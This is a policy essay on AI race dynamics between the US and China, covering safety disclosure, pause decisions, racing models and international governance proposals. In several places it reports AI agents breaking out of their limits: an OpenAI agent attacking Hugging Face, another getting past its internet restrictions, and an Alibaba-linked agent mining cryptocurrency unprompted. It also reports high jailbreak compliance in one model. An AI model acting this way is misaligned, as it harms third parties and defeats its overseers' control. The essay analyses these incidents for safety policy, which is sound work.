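Anthropic's 2028 paper says that as of 2025 only 3 of 13 top Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results. None had published tests of whether their models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These numbers come from a competitor and are at least several months out of date, so they are a poor guide to what the companies publish now.

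Other evidence points in the same direction but shows a less sharp contrast between countries. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that Max Tegmark leads, graded eight AI companies on safety, relying heavily on what they had published. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, all got grades in the D range, but so did the American companies Meta and xAI. A country's form of government evidently doesn't determine how much its companies publish.

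Some Chinese disclosures come late. DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 model with an article in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model for anyone to download. Outsiders can fill some of the gap by testing open-weight models themselves. An American government centre found that a version of R1 complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests under a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, has also tested Chinese and Western models for biological, chemical and hacking risks since late 2025 and published the results. But outsiders cannot test models that a company has not released, such as the internal research model that was the main attacker in the Hugging Face incident.

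Chinese researchers sometimes reveal accidents. Around the end of 2025, a team connected with Alibaba reported, in a short passage of a long technical paper, that an agent in training had begun mining cryptocurrency without being told to. No Chinese company seems to have announced a break-in like OpenAI's. It is hard to know whether this is because Chinese agents are less capable, because fewer people are looking, or because somebody has kept quiet.

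The Chinese government may know more than the public does. Companies must assess the security of public chatbots and register them with the internet regulator, and since November 2025 they have had to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities within hours. But the state can punish a company that tells outsiders first. In 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a dangerous flaw in software used around the world and told the volunteers who maintained the software. China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

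### Whether the CCP would stop sooner

Some people who fear an uncontrollable superintelligence think China might be the safer place to build one. They argue that the CCP is determined to stay in power and has never tolerated rivals, and that an AI nobody could control would be a rival. The party already has members and officials inside the companies, so it could watch for trouble without waiting for a whistleblower. It could also halt a project at once, as it halted Ant Group's share offering in 2020, without persuading a court or a legislature.

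The CCP has slowed AI for political reasons before. In 2023 it kept Chinese chatbots from opening fully to the public until regulators approved them. Baidu had to wait until the end of August. More recently, after Trump agreed to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China, the CCP discouraged companies from buying them because it wanted a Chinese chip industry. It has also publicised court rulings that companies may not dismiss workers just because AI can do their jobs. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China needed systems to warn of AI's risks and respond to emergencies.

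These examples show that the party will give up some speed for censorship, self-sufficiency and jobs, all of which officials can see. But a few engineers would be the first to see a model slipping out of control, and they might lose their bonuses or be blamed for carelessness if they reported it. The party's top leaders, who most fear a rival, would depend on those engineers to tell them.

If a warning has to pass through five people to reach someone who can stop a project, and each has an 80% chance of passing it on, it will arrive only about a third of the time. If the news instead has four separate ways to get out, such as through an employee, a victim, a rival or a journalist, and each has just a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 76%. Real channels are not this independent, but the Hugging Face incident is consistent with this reasoning. The warnings inside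 OpenAI in May and June had no effect, and the victim exposed the attack in July. Sen's argument about newspapers and famine also relies on the advantage of having several ways for news to get out.

The party's motive also covers only threats to the party. A Chinese agent that broke into an Australian website would not endanger the CCP, and admitting the break-in could be damaging. Schneier (2026) remarked in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that if the attacker had been a Chinese company's model, "this would be an international crisis". A Chinese company and its government would therefore have more reason than OpenAI to keep such an accident quiet.

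### The American pauses

American companies slowed down in 2026. In August OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks some training of models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got past restrictions on its internet access. California alleges that the company detected this within minutes but that the training run continued for another two hours. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and testing that involved tool use by its most capable models, and later that month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it had shelved a model planned for October.

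These pauses weaken the claim that only an authoritarian state would slow AI development. They also show how much the decision to pause depends on publicity. OpenAI did not pause after the early warnings, but it paused training after the July Hugging Face attack became public and several states began asking questions. The attack was much more serious than the earlier signs, so the company might have paused even if the attack had stayed secret, but public attention made it harder to carry on as before.

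No law or government order required the pauses. Each company decided for itself when to stop and resume, which is a fragile arrangement when rivals may keep going. In February 2026 Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, partly because less careful companies could overtake one that paused. A Chinese government order to stop would bind every company in China, but the leadership would first have to know that the order was needed.

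Democracy therefore makes the world more likely to hear about an AI accident, and this seems to be a real advantage over China. But it is a much weaker guide to how quickly those in charge will act once they know, and we can infer little from it about whether the public would hear of an accident in a secret government project. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth in 1992. In 1949 the American nuclear plant at Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine over Washington State as part of a secret experiment. Local people found out in 1986, after journalists and campaigners had pressed for the records.

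An AGI project under military secrecy would handle accidents more like Hanford than Hugging Face. Its staff could go to prison for talking about them, METR could not publish transcripts, and a foreign government might not be told that the AI had entered its systems. Inspectors with security clearances and a duty to report to Congress could restore some of the lost openness, but only if the law gave them access before an accident happened.

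## Choosing between national and international AGI projects

Someone can want a democracy to control AGI and still oppose a race to make that happen. Racing might improve the democracy's chance of winning, but it might also make the winner more likely to lose control of its AI, or it might lead to a war before anyone wins. Whether racing is worthwhile depends on how much better a democratic controller would be and how much danger the race adds.

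### When racing is worth the risk

A formula makes the trade explicit:

Expected value = (1 − r) × [p × D + (1 − p) × A]

Here r is the chance of a catastrophe, such as human extinction, and a catastrophe has a value of 0. p is the chance that the democracy gets AGI first, given that there is no catastrophe. D is the value of the world if the democracy wins, and A is its value if the authoritarian state wins.

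Suppose D is 100 and going slowly gives the democracy a 70% chance of winning, with a 10% chance of catastrophe, while racing raises these to 85% and 15%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If A is 40, going slowly is worth 0.90 × (70 + 12), or 73.8, while racing is worth 0.85 × (85 + 6), or about 77.4. The table repeats the calculation for other values of A. Its last column gives the highest chance of catastrophe at which racing is still better.

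| Value of an authoritarian win (A) | Going slowly | Racing | Highest acceptable risk from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 84.6 | 82.5 | 12.8% |
| 40 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 18.9% |
| 0 | 63.0 | 72.3 | 25.9% |
| −50 | 49.5 | 65.9 | 36.1% |

Racing and going slowly are equally good when A is about 65. So two people could agree on the risks and on who is likely to win but still disagree about racing, because only one thinks life under the CCP would be tolerable.

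If A is below 0, an authoritarian victory would be worse than catastrophe. With A at −50, racing is worthwhile even if it more than triples the chance of disaster. But anyone who holds this view should also prefer human extinction to a certain CCP victory, which few people would accept. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a paper about racing to superintelligence, quotes the physicist Arthur Compton taking the opposite position. When scientists wondered whether the first atomic test might destroy the Earth's atmosphere, Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

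### How bad an authoritarian future would be

The case for a fairly high A is that most people might live well. Central planning has usually failed partly because planners could not gather the information contained in market prices. A superintelligence might gather it, or at least avoid blunders as large as the Great Leap Forward. The economy might become so complicated that markets still did better, but even an inefficient economy run by superintelligence could make everyone much richer than people are now. The CCP says it wants "common prosperity", and it can overrule companies that don't want to pay for it. American companies might successfully oppose the taxes needed to support people who lost their jobs to AI.

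China's growth since 1979 is some evidence that the CCP can make people better off. It isn't evidence that only the CCP's system could have done so, because Taiwan and South Korea also grew very quickly, first as dictatorships and then as democracies.

A strict utilitarian might add that the CCP's persecution of minorities would matter less in a future with trillions of people, since its victims would be a tiny share of them. This reasoning is cold, and the share might be so small partly because the government had forcibly assimilated the minorities or left them out when it settled new places.

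The main argument for a low A concerns a much more distant future. Over the past few centuries, many societies have come to care more about peasants, women, ethnic minorities and, to a small extent, animals. The people who first argued for these changes were usually unpopular, and those in power often tried to silence them. Our descendants may well think we are making moral mistakes as serious as slavery. A society in which people can argue for strange ideas has a better chance of noticing such mistakes than one in which a party decides what is true.

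This could matter enormously if AI makes it possible to create huge numbers of digital minds that can feel pleasure and pain. A government that decided too early whether those minds deserve any consideration might be wrong about most of the beings that will ever exist. On this view, a future in which every Chinese citizen was comfortable could still be worth only a small fraction of the best future available. A might be 80 if it measures how well citizens live, but 5 if it measures how much of the best available future's value the world achieves.

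Taiwan suggests that the problem is the CCP and not Chinese culture. It shares much of the mainland's heritage, but in 2019 it became the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage, after years of campaigning and a court ruling. The CCP's one-child policy showed that the party was willing to decide how many children its citizens could have, which is a worrying precedent for a government that might one day decide which minds to create. The policy probably affected the size of China's population less than most people suppose, because births per woman had already fallen from about 6 to 2.7 between 1970 and 1977, under earlier restrictions.

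This argument has some weaknesses. Authoritarian governments have sometimes imposed moral progress from above, as the CCP did in 1950 when it banned arranged marriages and gave wives equal legal rights. Free countries also commit terrible wrongs for a long time while people argue about them. Americans have been free to campaign against factory farming for decades, but American farms still kill billions of animals a year. D is therefore the value of a future in which people might correct their mistakes, which is much less than the value of one in which they certainly would.

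A free society might also let some groups do terrible things. If people could leave for space colonies with vast computing power and make their own rules, a cruel group might create digital minds in order to torment them. Clare Harris and her colleagues asked people in several countries whether they would create a system that made "deserving people" suffer unbearable pain forever. About 16–19% of Chinese participants and 10–14% of American participants consistently endorsed such ideas. Online surveys are a poor guide to opinions this abstract, and careless answers seem to have been more common in China, so the difference between the countries may not be real. Even 10% is alarming, though, and control by someone with these views is one of the few plausible ways the future could be worse than nothing.

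Finally, the argument assumes that the free society lasts. If a democracy has a 99% chance of surviving each decade, its chance of surviving 459 decades is below 1%. A temporary democracy could still do much good if it settled the most important questions well before it ended.

The long-run argument is a good reason to think A is well below D, but it doesn't establish whether A is above or below 65. It also supports both sides of the trade-off, because extinction would end moral progress.

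### A model of a race

In the first calculation, racing raised the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed how such an increase could arise in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016).

In their model, each team has some level of skill and chooses how much effort to put into safety, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. Its AI is safe with a probability equal to the safety level it chose. A team gets 1 point if it wins with a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins with a safe AI, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, it doesn't care who wins.

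Suppose two teams each know how skilled the other is. The leader's safety level is then its lead in skill divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the other team would do better by cutting its own safety and overtaking. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, so there is a 70% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead to 0.6 would cut this to 40%.

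This supports the claim that a large lead increases safety. But halving the enmity to 0.5 would reduce the danger by the same amount. If a government increased its lead by a fifth through measures that also increased enmity by a fifth, the effects would cancel out. Export controls on chips could have this result if they persuaded China's leaders that America wanted to cripple their country.

In the model, r and A are also not independent. If D is 100, a team with an enmity of 0.6 values its rival's victory at 40, and one with an enmity of 0.2 values it at 80. The worse each team thinks losing would be, the more risk both take. People who persuade a government that a rival's victory would be intolerable may therefore make a disaster more likely, even if they are right about the rival.

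Armstrong and his colleagues also found that adding teams can increase the danger, and that more information about everyone's skill increases it too. A team that learns it has a close rival has a new reason to cut corners. This complicates arms control, because two countries that use inspections to check that they are both keeping to an agreement might also learn how close a race between them would be if the agreement broke down.

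The model is too simple to give real probabilities. It assumes that safety always slows development, although companies also need their AI to be reliable. It also assumes that the leader uses its whole lead for safety, but in Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028, America's lead of 12 to 24 months is still growing, which suggests that nobody is using it that way.

### Why a race could defeat its own purpose

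Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions that supporters of a race usually make: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. They argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous. They don't try to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

War could come before anyone finishes. An American superintelligence that could disable China's nuclear weapons would threaten China's survival, so China would have reason to attack the data centres while it still could, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this risk:

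- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. In that case it would not be racing, and America would have no need to race either.
- America might hide its project, but the data centres, power stations and chip purchases would be hard to conceal.
- China might hold off because it thought it could win. That requires a close race, in which neither side has time to spare for safety.

China could erase America's lead by stealing the research, but preventing the theft would make an attack more attractive to China. In simulation games run by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, players who were losing a race for very powerful AI regularly turned to military force. Real leaders would probably be more cautious because their own cities would be at risk. The Soviet Union chose spying when only America had atomic bombs, but it had no way to destroy the American project.

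If AGI would give one country a decisive advantage, the danger of losing control of it is also greater. A decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden jump in ability, because other countries could keep up or intervene if AI improved gradually. A sudden jump would leave the least time to discover that methods for controlling weaker AI no longer worked.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race would also make it easier for the people in charge of an American project to seize power at home, because the project would have to be fast and secret. Suppose an American win had a 20% chance of ending in a dictatorship worth 40, which would reduce D in the formula to 88. With A at 40, racing would still be slightly better than going slowly, by 68.7 to 66.2. But if the speed and secrecy of a race raised the chance of dictatorship to 30%, racing would be worse, at 64.3.

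### Whether each side would hold back

Many people who accept these dangers still think a race is inevitable, because each country would cheat on any agreement. They are thinking of a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think a race for superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to race only if the other is racing. They illustrate it with these scores for a country:

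| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10q on average, while racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1. Holding back is therefore better if q is more than one in nine, or about 11%. With these scores, two governments would both hold back even if they barely trusted each other and inspections were far from perfect.

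The result depends heavily on the score of 2 for racing alone. If a government thought that winning such a race was worth 9, it would hold back only if q was above 50%. If it thought winning was worth more than 10, the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma again. Aschenbrenner and Amodei clearly think a democratic victory would be worth a great deal. A leader might also value winning highly, for selfish reasons. Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want to survive, but in selectorate theory, leaders are assumed to want to stay in office. A president or party secretary who controlled superintelligence might never have to leave.

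Fear could also cause a race, even without ambition. In another of their examples, America thinks building a superintelligence has a 10% chance of ending in disaster. It also thinks that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad. America therefore builds it. China could reason the same way. If each side could bring the other's 20% estimate below 10%, for example by letting inspectors in, neither would have this reason to race.

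### Tegmark's objection

In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark makes a blunter argument against the entente strategy. He thinks the race to AGI is what he calls a suicide race, in which everyone loses if anyone finishes, because companies are much closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He says people who compare it to an arms race are mistaken, because the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

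If Tegmark is right, r is already high, and adding to it does much more harm than it would if r were low. Raising r from 10% to 15% reduces the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about a twentieth, while raising it from 80% to 90% cuts that chance in half. In our example, racing increased the democracy's chance of winning from 70% to 85%. That gain would be far too small to make up for halving the chance of avoiding catastrophe, even if an authoritarian win were worth nothing.

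A commenter on Tegmark's essay suggested that people like Amodei favour racing because they think permanent authoritarian rule is much more likely than losing control of AI. Another replied that the two sides might agree about authoritarianism more than they realised. Suppose both think there is a 60% chance of permanent authoritarian rule if humans keep control of AI. Their estimates of the overall chance will still differ if they disagree about how likely humans are to keep control. Someone who thinks that chance is 90% will estimate the overall chance of permanent authoritarian rule at 54%, while someone who thinks it is 10% will estimate 6%.

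Tegmark proposes developing "tool AI" instead, meaning AI that people can control. Companies could sell as much of it as they liked if it met national safety standards, but they could not develop AGI until they showed that they could control it. He wants numerical evidence, like that for jet engines, whose failure rate is below 0.0001% per hour of use. He expects America and China to adopt such standards to protect themselves, as they did for medicines and aircraft, and later to press other countries to do the same.

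A major advantage of this plan is that neither government has to trust the other at first. Its weakness is the standard, because nobody can safely test superintelligences until they fail, as engineers can with thousands of engines. Commenters also objected that a helpful tool could quickly help build something much more dangerous, and that a country might fall behind if its AI had to stay within such limits. One asked what America should do if China were determined to build AGI quickly with worse safety plans, and could see only two options, getting there first or hoping that China changed its mind. Elsewhere in the discussion, Tegmark said that China's leaders seem more worried than Western ones about AI causing human extinction, but the evidence for this is fairly weak.

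### Who would answer to whom

Besides racing to build AGI or stopping work on it, governments could organise its development in several ways, each of which would make different people accountable.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who could hold them to account |
|---|---|---|
| One American project | The president and the project's managers | Congress, courts and American voters, if they know enough |
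| Several companies | Executives and boards | Shareholders, customers, competitors and regulators |
| An American-led coalition | Mostly the American government and companies | The same people, and allies that can withhold supplies |
| A jointly governed project | A board of member governments | The other members, and voters in each country |
| A negotiated slowdown | Each government, within agreed limits | The other governments, through inspections |

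A single American project would end the race between American companies, which could reduce the chance of a disaster. It would also put all the most powerful AI under one command. An engineer who objected to an order could not leave to do the same work for a competitor, and no independent company would have a model good enough to check the government's. Merging the companies would lower r but also lower D, and the government would have to compensate with strong congressional oversight.

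Leaving AGI to several companies keeps more centres of power, but none of them has institutions designed to govern a country. Forethought argues that if a company's AI made it extremely powerful, the chief executive might outwit or ignore the board. Forethought expects the government to step in before that could happen. America would then have a national project anyway, but officials would have set it up in a hurry without involving other countries.

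Foreigners could gain a stake in these companies by buying shares. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes encouraging this worldwide, together with stronger corporate governance rules and protection against governments seizing the companies. This could start immediately because stock markets already exist, which is an advantage if AGI is close. Foreign shareholders would receive some of the profits and might have votes. But most of the world's poor couldn't afford shares and would get nothing unless somebody bought shares for them. Foreign shareholders could also do little if the American government took over a company for national security reasons.

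In a coalition such as the one Amodei describes, partner countries would get access to American AI in return for their support, but no formal say in how America used it. Their influence would come from what they could refuse to sell. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese and German firms supply essential materials and parts. This influence is strongest now and could vanish if AGI helped America make these goods itself, so allies that want a say should bargain before AGI arrives.

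### Intelsat as a model for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed turning that influence into votes. His plan, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is based on Intelsat, an organisation that America and its allies set up in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains how voting in Intelsat worked. America began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules kept its share from ever falling below 50.5%. But on 14 kinds of important decision, America also needed the agreement of countries holding another 12.5% of the votes, which meant winning over some Europeans. For some of these, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so the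 Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them forever. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

Intelsat reached every inhabited continent by 1969. The founding agreement was temporary, and America kept its promise to negotiate a permanent one, even though it expected to lose power. From 1973 America's share of the votes could not exceed 40%, and an American company gradually gave up managing the system.

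This is an encouraging example of a democracy sharing control of an important technology when it could have acted alone. America shared control because it wanted to impress poorer countries during the Cold War and because a worldwide system needed ground stations on other countries' land. It also had much less to lose than it would with AGI, because controlling communications satellites could not make America impossible to resist.

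The nine founding members in MacAskill's version would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. The United States would have 52% of the shares, and the other founders would split 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries that agreed not to train the most advanced models themselves, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to countries, companies and individuals. The project would hire one or more AI companies to do the work.

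With 52% of the shares, America could win most votes alone, and everyone else together could never outvote it. As Forethought puts it, America would "call the shots day to day". Decisions about what goals to give the AI, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so America would need the support of at least five of the other eight founders. That support could be all it needs. Companies could buy up to 23% of the shares but would get no votes, so if they bought the full 23% and only voting shares counted, America would have 52 of the remaining 77, which is just over two-thirds.

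The plan also includes physical safeguards meant to stop America from seizing the project once it succeeds. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, all the founders' leaders would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down, and the AI's weights would be encrypted and divided between the founders. These safeguards might not be enough, because an American government willing to break the treaty could send soldiers to the data centres on its own territory and disable the switches, and by then it might have an AI that was very good at breaking into computers. The safeguards would help most by making a seizure slow and obvious.

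An international project run by a board of democratic governments should be harder to turn into a dictatorship than an American one. MacAskill argues that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so most of the governments on the board would probably resist a leader who did, and each would have reason to fear the others. The advantage is smaller for people outside the member countries, because the governments on the board could agree to ignore them, and British and American voters showed similar attitudes to foreigners in several of the surveys about war.

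Forethought gives several reasons for not giving the whole world a vote. America would be unlikely to accept it. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people approved of government by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project. Forethought also argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while moving from a few hundred million to 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten or somewhat more. This is a fair point about the variety of moral opinions a project would consider, but it is much less persuasive about whose interests the project would protect, since a Nigerian with no vote gains little from many Canadians having one.

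China is the hardest problem for the plan. MacAskill would encourage it to join later, and he leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make that easier. Countries that stopped training advanced models would get cheap access to the project's AI, a promise that it would not violate their sovereignty, and some free shares. Half of these shares would be divided equally between countries and half by population. If every country qualified, China would get about 0.9% of the project. From Beijing's point of view, the offer is to stop training advanced models in return for that stake in a project in which America has over half the votes. The Baruch Plan failed partly because it asked a rival to accept a similar risk.

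MacAskill also wants the project to be much larger than any company's, with training runs perhaps three or ten times as big, so that its lead would be long enough to pause during an intelligence explosion. He accepts that this would make AGI arrive sooner. The plan might reduce the danger if the project did pause, but China would see a huge acceleration years before it saw any restraint. A United Nations project that included China could avoid this problem. However, disagreements between the major powers might paralyse it, and the American government has rejected centralised international control of AI.

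### A slowdown and the talks with China

In a negotiated slowdown, America and China would each agree not to train AI above some level of ability until both were satisfied that it was safe. They would not have to build anything together. Each government would be accountable to the other, but neither would become more answerable to its own people or anyone else. The slowdown would also leave the CCP in power at home, with all the AI it already has.

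Such an agreement needs inspections that reveal enough to prevent cheating without revealing military secrets. Research on arms control by Andrew Coe, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggests that this is easiest when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and is not in use throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence meets both conditions, because building it would require the largest data centres, which satellites can see. But AI companies also train commercial models in such data centres, and an inspector might struggle to tell a model for writing software from an early step towards superintelligence. Limits on the computing power used for training would be easier to check, at least until better methods let developers build more capable models with less of it.

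In September 2026 Trump and Xi took a small step in this direction at a summit in Washington. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House expected the talks to begin by November. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

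US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, a week before Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. He didn't mention limits on development, and in September Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead.

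The channel could still prevent a war. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese power company by accident, a quick call from Washington might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. But Washington would have to know about the break-in first. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would need laws requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. California had already decided that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's reporting threshold. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

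Chris McGuire, a former official at the National Security Council, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the two countries could agree on for now. In his view, America is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes both sides reluctant to stop. In the race model, this is the dangerous position. A larger American lead might make it safer, if China did not respond with force and America used the time to be careful. Lower enmity would also make it safer, and the talks are one of the few ways to reduce enmity that don't depend on which country is ahead.

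The talks would also be useful if a serious accident changed both governments' minds. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each country need only believe there is an 11% chance that the other will hold back. The two countries would reach even that level of trust more easily if their officials had already exchanged warnings about smaller accidents and found that the warnings were true.
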